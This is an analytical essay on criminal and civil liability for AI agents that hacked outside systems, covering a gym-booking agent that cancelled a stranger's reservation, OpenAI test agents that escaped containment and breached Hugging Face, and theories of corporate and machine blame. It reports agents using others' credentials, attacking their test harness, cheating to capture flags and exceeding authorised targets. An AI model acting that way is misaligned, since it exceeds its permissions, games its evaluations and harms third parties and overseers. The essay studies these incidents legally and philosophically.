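*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people instructed machine agents to carry out tasks where cheating paid. Participants asked for more cheating when they could get the machine to be dishonest without telling it precisely what to do. The tasks were not break-ins, and the result concerns what people requested, so it doesn't show that users of AI agents often want them to hack. But it suggests that some people who would not write "lie about the result" will choose a setting or a goal that leads to the same lie.

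People have long used vague instructions to get others to do wrong on their behalf. A sales director who tells her staff to hit a target "whatever it takes" may never mention bribes, and if one of them pays a bribe, she can truthfully say that she didn't explicitly ask for it. But if she expected bribes and deliberately avoided mentioning them, she wanted the bribery as much as if she had ordered it. The vagueness was part of how she got it done. It also makes her intent harder to prove, which may be why she chose it.

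A human employee may balk at the director's hint, ask what she means, or later testify that everyone understood her. An AI agent may simply look for a way to meet the target. But there is often a written record of the user's requests and the agent's reports, which can help a prosecutor show what the user knew when he typed the next vague message.

Most requests are vague, so vagueness alone proves nothing. It becomes suspicious when the user has reason to expect wrongdoing, could easily rule it out, and does not. Andrew's second request partly fits this description, because he had seen the agent break one rule and he set no limit on how it might move him up. ASD (2026) describes the cancellation as something he "didn't explicitly approve", so someone could say that he approved it implicitly.

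His attempt to reverse the cancellation is evidence against that. But if he asks the same agent next month to find him a place in a full class, and again doesn't mention the gym's rules, he will find it much harder to say he didn't know what he was asking for.

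## When the developer is to blame

Andrew could only guess what his agent might do. The people who trained the model and wrote the software around it had more information on which to base a prediction, and courts considered the position of such people long before AI agents existed. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental worm to show how weak computer security was. The worm got into machines by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords and using connections between machines that trusted each other. It checked whether each machine already held a copy. Morris feared that administrators would keep the worm out by making their machines falsely report one, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when a machine reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would make this check,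 and computers across the country slowed down or crashed.

At the time, the federal hacking statute punished anyone who intentionally gained access to certain computers without authorisation and so caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It was enough that he had meant his program to enter computers on which he had no account. The trial judge had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

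Congress has since rewritten the damage provisions, but one of them keeps the rule from *Morris*. Someone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and causes damage and loss can be guilty even if they were not careless about the damage.

Morris did not pick each computer that his worm entered, but he wrote the routine that found them, and he released the worm to make entries of that kind. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into software, but only into test targets that it was entitled to attack, and the agents themselves chose Hugging Face. Under *Morris*, developers who wanted a break-in cannot defend themselves by saying that they did not expect the damage. The case is much less useful to a prosecutor when the developer did not expect the break-in itself.

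### Whether prosecutors could charge an AI company

American lawyers disagree about whether a prosecutor could charge a company over the break-ins of 2026. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be a big stretch to say any of the companies had been trying to hack anyone. He allows that an agent may act intentionally, but expects this to be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

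Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, is more open to prosecuting a developer. He says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent then did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

FBI Director Kash Patel set a higher bar when he told Congress in September that he wants to go after people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". This would cover someone who trains a model to steal credit card numbers and sells it to gangs, but none of the laboratories that disclosed break-ins. Patel was describing how the FBI should use its resources, not defining the crime. He added that people shouldn't be punished for lawfully creating something that a criminal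 then altered. That is reasonable, but no criminal had altered the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Zweiback's view fits ordinary ideas about blame better than Patel's does, because people can deserve blame for risks they take with other people's property. But under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the hacking statute, reckless damage is a crime only if somebody intended the access. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says he would not consider a charge under the current statute. Prosecutors might have an easier time if reckless testing shut down a hospital and a patient died, because states punish reckless killing whatever the defendant was trying to do. Indiana prosecuted Ford under such a law.

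### Do design choices amount to intent?

In *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, the programmer Edaqa Mortoray (2026) argues that the companies intended the break-ins. They chose what text to train their models on and what to leave out. They rewarded some outputs and rejected others, decided what tools and internet access the models would have, and set numerical limits on what the models could do. They had also advertised models for security work, which includes finding ways to break into systems. Mortoray accepts that nobody can predict a model's output by inspecting its parts, but says the output is "not wholly unpredictable". He concludes that the companies blame emergent behaviour to avoid prosecution.

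He is right that training affects whether a model attempts break-ins. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, only the model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring went ahead with the attack. This shows that training can cause break-ins, but not that the developer intended them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test also applies to the company. OpenAI would surely have preferred an equally skilled and persistent model that never left its authorised targets, since the attack on Hugging Face brought it lawsuits and gave it nothing it wanted. The attack was therefore a side effect rather than an end or a means. OpenAI intended to make a model that was good at exploiting software and slow to give up.

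A bank's sales targets are a useful comparison because they also work by reward. For years, Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell each customer more accounts, and staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The managers who set the targets wanted real sales, which earn a bank more than empty accounts do, so setting the targets didn't show that they intended to deceive customers. But senior managers kept up the pressure after they learned that it was leading to fake accounts, and this made them much more culpable. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

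Mortoray also says that intent transfers, so someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still has the required intent. Criminal law has a similar rule, under which a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. But the rule transfers only a guilty intention. Someone who fires at a paper target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by did not intend to shoot anyone, though he may have been reckless about where the bullet would go. OpenAI's agents were likewise supposed to attack targets on the company's own range.

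He is more persuasive when he complains about secrecy, because outsiders can't judge what a company wanted from its model without a detailed account of how the model was trained. The most useful evidence would be the records of what the company rewarded. A scoring program that checks only whether an agent has brought back the flag gives full marks to an agent that cheated. Staff who didn't notice this were careless, but staff who read transcripts of agents leaving their permitted targets, and kept rewarding them because the scores were rising, would be much closer to the Wells Fargo managers.

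### How a company can have a guilty mind

So far "OpenAI intended" has been shorthand, since a company has no mind apart from the people who work for it. Legal systems differ on whose thoughts count as the company's.

American federal law has the broadest rule. A company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, in a case about a railway whose staff had paid illegal rebates. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction under competition law for a purchasing agent's threats to a supplier, although his managers had told him not to make them.

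This explains a remark by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Johnson, Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incidents would make them read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt". If the agents had been human employees, OpenAI's instruction to use only the specified flaw would not have protected it from liability, just as Hilton's instruction did not protect Hilton.

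But the rule attributes a guilty person's state of mind to the company. An AI agent is not an employee, and the Ninth Circuit has described one as a tool. A company could therefore reduce its exposure to criminal charges by replacing staff with agents that behave no better. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2020 that courts should sometimes treat a corporation's algorithms as part of its mind. No American court has applied this idea to hacking by an AI agent, so for now prosecutors would have to prove that a human had the guilty state of mind.

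When deciding whether a company is at fault, English law has traditionally looked only at its most senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shop manager failed to notice that his supermarket was charging more for washing powder than the price on its posters. The House of Lords held that he was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind and will", so his failure was not Tesco's. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for fraud and other economic crimes to include senior managers. Under the traditional rule, a developer's liability would depend heavily on whether a warning about escaping agents reached the board or stayed with the engineers.

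Some American courts have treated a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report it. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that if several employees each know part of the reporting duty and together know all of it, the bank knows all of it. On this approach, if one engineer at a laboratory knows that agents have reached the internet, and a colleague who hasn't heard restarts the test, the company has restarted the test knowing that its agents could get out.

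Other courts have rejected pooling. Even where it is allowed, combining the facts that different employees know cannot show that the company intended a break-in if every employee wanted a safe test.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company by proving that it authorised or permitted the offence. One way is to show that the board or a senior manager authorised or permitted it. Another is to show that the company had a "corporate culture" that encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. Culture here means the attitudes, policies and practices of the company or the relevant part of it. For offences of negligence, a court can also judge the company's conduct as a whole, even if no single employee was negligent.

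The culture rule may matter in practice, since an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. A prosecutor would need to show more than a hurry to release models, because a company can hurry and still treat other people's computers as off limits. It would be much stronger evidence if staff heard that agents were entering outside systems and regarded this as a normal part of testing. The prosecutor would also have to show that people at the company caused the access, since the rule can only supply a missing state of mind.

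### What developers knew before July 2026 and afterwards

Whether a developer was reckless or negligent depends on what it knew or should have known at the time, and this changed quickly.

OpenAI had a warning almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2024 it reported on a hacking exercise in which the target server had failed to start. Its model o1 scanned the network, found a set-up mistake that gave it control of the software running the exercise, and started a new copy of the target with an added command that printed the flag, the secret text it had been asked to find. No outsider was harmed, but OpenAI had seen a model respond to an impossible task by attacking the software that ran the test.

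Anthropic had a warning closer to the gym case. In February 2026, it published a report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Andrew's agent reportedly used. During testing, the model had found a login token for the software site GitHub and used it, although it recognised that the token belonged to somebody else. Anthropic therefore knew, two months before the gym case, that this model sometimes used other people's access to finish a job.

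This doesn't make the release reckless unless the risk was also unjustifiable, and Anthropic has to weigh the model's occasional trespasses against everything users do with it. Whether the risk is justified depends partly on how often the model trespasses, how much harm it does and what better training would cost. Developers also have a good reason to test whether a model can hack, and may have to remove its safeguards to do so. This justifies running the test, but not running it in an environment that fails to contain the model. A laboratory may likewise have good reasons to study a dangerous virus and still be reckless if it does so with a broken air filter.

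The warnings became more specific in the weeks before the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the events alleged in a private lawsuit. By 26 May, agents in OpenAI's tests had reached the internet through Artifactory, a tool meant to supply them with software. On 26 June they took administrator control of it. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face.

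OpenAI's restart on 7 July corresponds to Andrew's second request. The company's culpability depends mostly on what its staff understood by then. If they thought they had repaired an ordinary fault, they were at most negligent. If they knew that agents had broken out and suspected it could happen again, restarting was reckless. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

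After July, no major developer could say it had not considered that its models might hack other organisations. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all reported that theirs had done so. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a repetition would be at least "knowing".

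He is right about knowing the risk, but knowing that agents can break into companies is different from knowing that a particular test will lead to a break-in, especially if the developer has since improved its defences. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The developer would be less to blame for a break-in that got past all of these measures than for one that used the same weakness as before.

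Cheating in tests is also a warning. It differs from hacking a stranger, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to cheat. If a developer's model cheated far more often than rivals' models, the developer could not easily claim that nobody knows how to make a model cheat less.

Even a low rate of cheating can make it almost certain that some agent will cheat if a developer runs enough of them. Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its runs and each run is independent. The chance of at least one cheat is about 63 per cent in 100 runs and almost 100 per cent in 1,000. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July. If a developer is virtually certain that some agent will misbehave, it may seem to have obliquely intended the misbehaviour.

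That goes too far as a general rule. A firm that builds enough tunnels can be practically certain that a worker will eventually die in one, but nobody thinks it intends the death if it takes proper care. The firm can predict a death across many projects, but can't connect it to any one decision. If a developer's agents had escaped and broken into outside systems every time it ran a test, and it ran the same test again in the same leaky environment, it would know what that particular decision would lead to. Mortoray's conclusion could be correct in that case, but because of the developer's decision to repeat the test rather than how it designed the model.

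### The suits against OpenAI

The two main lawsuits over the Hugging Face hack are civil, not criminal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST is seeking a court order against further break-ins, but no damages.

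LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which came into force in January 2026. Under this law, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability, and LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

The nonprofit also has to show that it was harmed, since Hugging Face has not sued. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the attack instead of working on other projects. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

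California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and told the public that it strictly controlled its tests. It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had made only 27 of these public.

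The state is suing OpenAI under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it doesn't need to prove that OpenAI wanted a break-in. It asks for court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", in the sense that it knew its safeguards were inadequate. Proving this would show something like recklessness.

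OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first reply is a fair complaint about selective enforcement but a weak answer on foreseeability, because OpenAI can hardly call another break-in a surprise if every major laboratory has identified the problem. The second reply concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, which counts in its favour for the future but doesn't show what it knew on 7 July. No court has yet ruled on the merits of either suit.

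### A bill that would change the mental element

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the federal hacking statute. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports only that they plan to do so.

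*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face both if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Murphy says executives could go to prison.

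The bill would fill the gap in Zweiback's argument, because it would not require anyone to have intended the access. The words "should have known" describe negligence, so the test is stricter for developers than for operators. That is defensible, since developers see far more of what their models do. But every leading developer knows that its models can hack, because it tests them for that. A trial would therefore be about whether the precautions were reasonable, and a jury could send someone to prison for misjudging network security. Requiring recklessness instead would reserve prison for people who saw the danger and went ahead. Hawley mentioned such a requirement when he announced his plans, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

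The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing their own legislation on company liability.

### The people who write agent software

OpenAI both trained the models that attacked Hugging Face and ran the test. In the gym case these roles were separate. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, neither trained the model nor knew that Andrew was using it to book pilates. He described the incident to Information Age as a "pretty fun" case that shows how powerful agents can be. In his defence, he argued that any agent software could have done the same and that the newest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse.

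The first argument shows that OpenClaw was not unusually dangerous, which matters because courts compare a product with its competitors when they decide whether its design was defective. But this does not by itself excuse the developer, because a whole industry can be careless. A builder who leaves a roof without a guard rail is still at fault if other builders do the same.

The second argument makes the model responsible for preventing harm, but it covers only the newest models from the leading laboratories. OpenClaw's users can connect it to many others. Relying on the model might be reasonable if Steinberger knew which one people would use. Software that is safe only with a well-behaved model needs other protection when a user connects a worse one. An engineering director at the security company Illumio told Information Age that security can't depend only on whether an AI understands what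 is appropriate, and that people who run agents need independent safeguards.

OpenClaw could, for example, have asked Andrew to approve any request that cancels or deletes something before sending it. That check would not have required identifying whose booking it was. Andrew would have seen that the agent was about to cancel a reservation at the top of the waiting list, and by his account he would have said no. People who have to approve every step soon approve them without reading, and an agent that asks too often is not much use. But asking only before irreversible steps would interrupt users far less often.

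The developer of free, open-source software is harder to blame than a company that sells a service. Steinberger can't recall old copies of OpenClaw or stop users from removing a safeguard, and many volunteers wrote parts of the program. But he can choose its default settings, which most people leave alone. He also knew that his users might get into trouble, because months before the gym case became public he was saying that OpenClaw was for tech-savvy people who understand the risks. That warning may be a fair response if Andrew blames him, since Andrew works in the AI industry and chose to install the program, but it doesn't excuse harm to the stranger on the waiting list, who had not agreed to take any risk.

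## Whether the system itself can be culpable

A three-year-old may bite his sister on purpose to get her spade, and may even wait until their parents have left the room. They will tell him off, but they won't blame him as they would a man of thirty who did the same. So even if Andrew's agent intended to take the stranger's place away, it doesn't follow that the agent is culpable.

Criminal law separates the two as well. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child under 12 cannot commit an offence, however carefully the child planned the act. To convict a child of 12 or 13, prosecutors must also prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. In *RP v The Queen* (2016), the High Court of Australia explained that this kind of requirement means the child must have understood that the act was wrong by the moral standards of ordinary people, not just that it was naughty. Prosecutors can't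 prove this from the act alone, however bad it was.

### What blame responds to

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. On his account, we blame someone for the attitude their act shows towards other people. Philosophers who developed this idea call that attitude the "quality of will" behind an act, and they treat indifference, as well as malice, as grounds for blame.

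Resentment can be out of place because the person has an excuse, such as having slipped, so that the act expressed no bad attitude. It can also be out of place because we can't expect ordinary consideration from the person, as with a small child. In the second case, Strawson thought, we take an "objective attitude" and try to manage, treat or train the person instead of resenting them. ASD took much the same attitude to Andrew's agent when it described the cancellation as "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", which is how an engineer might describe a faulty product.

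Whether this attitude is right depends on what the agent is capable of. Most accounts of blame require that the agent understand moral reasons and be able to act on them. Quality-of-will theories also require that the act show ill will or a lack of regard for others.

### Stating a rule and understanding it

A language model can recite the Computer Misuse Act and explain why it is unfair to cancel a stranger's booking, but reciting is not enough to make it culpable. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) illustrates this with a parrot, which can repeat a libel without having the state of mind that libel requires.

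Psychologists have a better test for children, which checks whether they can tell a moral rule from a convention. By about the age of four, most children say that talking during a story would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Capable models answer such questions much as adults do, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because they learned from text that contains many answers of this kind.

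What an agent does without being asked is more informative. The agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines during the attack, but held back because of the ethical risks, applied a moral consideration to a new case, which takes more than repeating learned phrases. But most of the agents that joined the attack showed no such concern. Claude Opus 4.7 conceded that it had no authorisation when researchers pressed it, but it hardly ever raised the question itself. We wouldn't excuse a person for rarely using what they knew. An accountant who could pass an ethics exam but never thinks about ethics at work is more to blame than one who never learned any.

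The gym agent gave little sign of moral understanding. The Next Web points out that its apology expressed regret "at the method rather than the deed". The agent said it should have used a dry run and didn't mention what the stranger had lost. One message to Andrew is limited evidence, but by the standard in *RP*, it shows that the agent recognised it had made a mistake but not that it had wronged someone.

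Psychopaths can usually state moral rules but feel little for their victims, and courts convict them all the same. This makes it difficult to maintain, as some people do, that real understanding requires feeling, and that an agent which has never lost a place in a queue can't grasp why losing one matters. Neil Levy argues that psychopaths don't grasp moral wrongs well enough to be responsible, while Matthew Talbert thinks the contempt they show for their victims is enough for blame. Anyone who sides with Talbert needs a reason to excuse an AI agent other than its lack of feeling. One possibility is that a psychopath puts his own interests above other people's, whereas Andrew's agent had no obvious interest of its own in a pilates class.

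### Whether the agent could have complied

Andrew's agent didn't have to cancel a real booking. The agent itself named the alternative, and it could also have told Andrew that it couldn't check the flaw without affecting someone else.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), explain control in terms of responding to reasons. Roughly, a person controls an act if the process that produced it would recognise good reasons against acting, and would sometimes act on them. Anthropic's reruns come close to measuring this. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when a banner forbade access, and never when its operator did. It was therefore able to obey a prohibition that it saw. (That it sometimes stopped in the unchanged reruns proves less, since a die can also land differently on the next throw.)

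Claude Mythos 5 did worse, since it stopped only when a line of text left no doubt that its target was real. A person who stops only when she can no longer deny the danger has poor self-control, but few courts would say she has no self-control at all.

A harder objection is that training gave the agent its dispositions. In 1987, the philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up admiring his father and becomes just as cruel. JoJo acts on values he fully accepts, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible for his actions, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that those values are wrong. A model that training has rewarded for capturing flags is like JoJo in that it didn't choose its training. But unlike JoJo, who would go on defending the torture of his subjects, Opus 4.7 could see that it lacked permission as soon as somebody asked the right question.

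### Lack of regard

The published records contain no evidence that any agent bore ill will toward the people it harmed. An agent could more plausibly be accused of lacking regard for them. Andrew's agent tested its request on a real customer when a simulation might have been enough, as if the customer's loss didn't matter.

Something can be culpable for failing to show regard for others only if it is capable of regard. A hailstone that breaks a greenhouse is not at fault, because it cannot have regard for the gardener. If regard means feeling concern, an AI agent is capable of it only if it is conscious, which nobody has established. If regard means giving other people's interests some weight in a decision, AI agents are sometimes capable of it, as was the agent that spared Hugging Face's machines.

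The less demanding sense is enough for deciding how far to trust an agent, but it leaves out part of what blame is for. Someone who resents a friend's betrayal wants the friend to feel bad about it, and perhaps to do something difficult to make amends. The stranger at the gym could be furious with the agent, but the agent would have apologized just as politely for a spelling mistake, and it had nothing to give up to make amends.

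Agents are therefore only partly comparable to children. Children acquire these abilities roughly together and keep them. An agent can explain hacking law better than most adults, yet Mythos 5 was much more likely to ignore a limit on its task three steps after reading a reminder than immediately after reading it. A court's finding on whether such a system "understands" what it may not do would depend on when the system was tested.

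### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided most of these difficulties in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) by arguing that something can be a moral agent without a mind. In their account, an agent must exchange information with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside trigger, and be able to change the rules it acts on in light of experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or evil. For example, they consider a rescue dog that finds a missing person to be the source of a good action, even though the dog knows nothing about ethics.

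Andrew's agent plausibly passes this test. It read the gym's replies, continued through many steps on its own, and changed its approach based on what it found. But Floridi and Sanders claim only that artificial agents can be accountable for an action, as its source. They distinguish this from being responsible, which means deserving praise or blame. They propose modifying, disconnecting or deleting a bad agent, which is also what an engineer would do with a virus. So their theory doesn't imply that the gym agent was culpable.

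Deborah Johnson's 2006 paper denies that computers have intentions of the relevant kind, but it calls them moral entities, though not moral agents. A computer differs from a rock because people designed it to do something, and their choices take effect in situations they never see, as when the gym's booking system let one customer cancel another's place. In her view, we should therefore assess the designer, the machine and the user together, but blame only the people. Johnson disagrees with Floridi and Sanders more about the word "agent" than about who deserves blame. She worries that calling machines moral agents will distract attention from the people who make them. That is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show what machines are capable of.

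Christian List takes companies as his model. A company has no brain or feelings, but it can reach a decision that most of its directors oppose. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an AI agent, and company policy is to release it if it is both useful enough and safe enough.

| Director | Useful enough? | Safe enough? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
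| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on usefulness and safety separately and then applies the policy, the company releases an agent that two of its three directors wanted to hold back. List and Philip Pettit used cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a company can have judgments of its own. In their view, a company is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has enough control to act on its judgment. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions.

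He is right that responsibility can't require consciousness if companies are ever responsible in their own right. But a company gets its moral understanding from people. A director can lose sleep over a decision, and a manager can speak sincerely to a victim's family. An AI agent isn't made up of people, so it would need moral understanding of its own to be culpable, and the evidence that AI agents have this is patchy.

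Writers in 2025 and 2026 have generally been cautious about calling AI systems culpable. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how autonomous systems unsettle legal doctrines built on human intent and voluntary action. Gervais and Nay would let a court call an agent's conduct intentional for some purposes, but not convict the agent. Fenoglio requires an agent to have a place in a community that can demand reasons and impose sanctions, which is too strict as a test of intention but fits culpability well. Andrew's agent could give reasons when he asked, but it is much less clear what would count as a sanction for it, or which system would be sanctioned.

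### The model, the run and the assistant

To blame "the agent", we have to know what the word refers to. At least three things had a part in cancelling the booking.

| Candidate | Reason to blame it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Its dispositions help to explain the act and may produce similar acts elsewhere | It was doing harmless work in many other conversations at the time |
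| The single run | It had the information and chose the request | It ended soon afterwards |
| Andrew's assistant, with its memory and accounts | It lasts, and can keep a record of what it did | Andrew could connect it to another model, which might behave quite differently |

A single run of the model is the closest match for a person who commits a crime, because it made the choice. But blame usually continues after the act, and a run can't answer for anything once its conversation has ended. Changing the trained model is the right way to prevent a repetition, but the model is a poor target for blame, just as a whole hot-tempered family isn't to blame when one brother throws a punch.

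The assistant is the best candidate for culpability over time. The philosopher John Locke held that being conscious of having done a past act makes someone the same person who did it, and so answerable for it. An assistant with a memory file has something like this, since it can read that it cancelled a booking in April. Unlike a person's memory, the file can be copied. If Andrew copied it to ten new assistants, all ten would "remember" the cancellation, but it would be absurd to say that there were now ten culprits. Something similar happened in the Hugging Face attack, when an agent passed its notes to a new agent that continued its project.

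### Hallevy's three models of AI crime

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace. In 2015 Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

Nobody could have put the program on trial, because software is not a legal person, as Hayden Delaney pointed out in comments on the gym case quoted in The Next Web. But legal personhood is a status that legislatures grant for practical reasons. Companies have it, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand has had it since 2017. A newborn baby is a legal person who can own a house but can't be guilty of anything. So Delaney's point explains why no court can convict Andrew's agent today, but it doesn't settle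 whether the agent deserves blame or whether the law should change.

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models of who or what could be guilty when an AI system does what an offence forbids. In one of them, "perpetration via another", the system is an innocent agent and the guilty person is whoever used it to commit the offence, such as a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night.

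The "natural-probable-consequence" model covers programmers and users who didn't plan the offence but should have foreseen it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) repeats Hallevy's example of a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that identified a worker as a threat to its task, used its hydraulic arm to push him into a machine and went back to work. (A man did die in such a factory in 1981, but the industrial robots of the time could not have reasoned like this.) Abbott and Sarch find the model's name odd because the legal rule it comes from normally applies to someone who has already helped with another crime, but Hallevy's model covers both that situation and ordinary negligence. It would cover a thief whose agent was supposed to steal card numbers but also shut down a hospital, because the thief was already involved in another crime. Andrew would at worst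 be negligent.

Under "direct liability", the AI system itself is guilty. Hallevy argues that if a system meets every element of an offence, both the conduct and the state of mind, there is no reason to treat it differently from a person or a company. He doesn't seem to welcome this, calling it an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless legislatures change the basic definitions of criminal law (Hallevy, 2015, *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*). On his argument, anyone who thinks a machine can't be guilty has to say which element it fails to meet.

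One answer is that the definitions assume a defendant capable of guilt. The definition of theft doesn't mention sanity or a minimum age, but a child below that age who meets every listed element is still not guilty. According to Kingston, Hallevy asks whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity, and one with a virus something like intoxication. But these defences assume that software normally has sound moral capacity, which is the point in dispute.

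An AI system may escape liability even for strict liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind. Kingston explains that on Hallevy's view a self-driving car's program could be guilty of speeding, which is such an offence. But Kingston also notes that a child or an animal counts as an innocent agent even for strict liability offences. If a child's incapacity is a defence to speeding, it is hard to see why a program's is not. The *Model Penal Code* also requires a voluntary act for nearly every offence, and Abbott and Sarch cite a definition under which only bodily movements guided by conscious thoughts count as voluntary. On that definition, an AI system with no body and no conscious thoughts would fail the requirement whatever it did.

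Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam conclude that Hallevy's models are novel but don't settle whether AI systems are culpable. That seems right. The models for convicting people work within their limits, but the direct liability model assumes that AI systems have a capacity philosophers still dispute.

### Why Abbott and Sarch would not punish AI

In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini places Hallevy among the "expansionists" and Abbott and Sarch among the moderates. Abbott and Sarch's argument is more useful because they consider the strongest case for punishing AI before rejecting it. They consider only what they call Hard AI Crime, in which a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the law can't trace it to anyone's criminal fault. In their example, a program that buys course materials for Harvard students learns from online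 discussions to order radioactive material, and students die even though its programmers and the university took reasonable care.

They argue that punishing the program would be justified only if the punishment brought real benefits, stayed within the limits that justice places on it, and was better than the alternatives.

They accept that the threat of punishment would probably not deter AI systems themselves, but argue that destroying a profitable system would deter the people who build, own and use such systems. A conviction might also comfort victims by officially recognising the wrong. They are wary of this benefit because a court that punishes whatever the public is angry with is giving in to a mob.

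Abbott and Sarch answer the objection, made on grounds of justice, that software can't be culpable. They argue that criminal law requires only legal culpability, which means acting with insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. A company shows this if it learns that its waste is leaking into a town's drinking water and carries on. An AI system could show it too, if it can take account of people's interests and legal limits but behaves as though they had little weight. Abbott and Sarch don't claim that such a system would be morally responsible.

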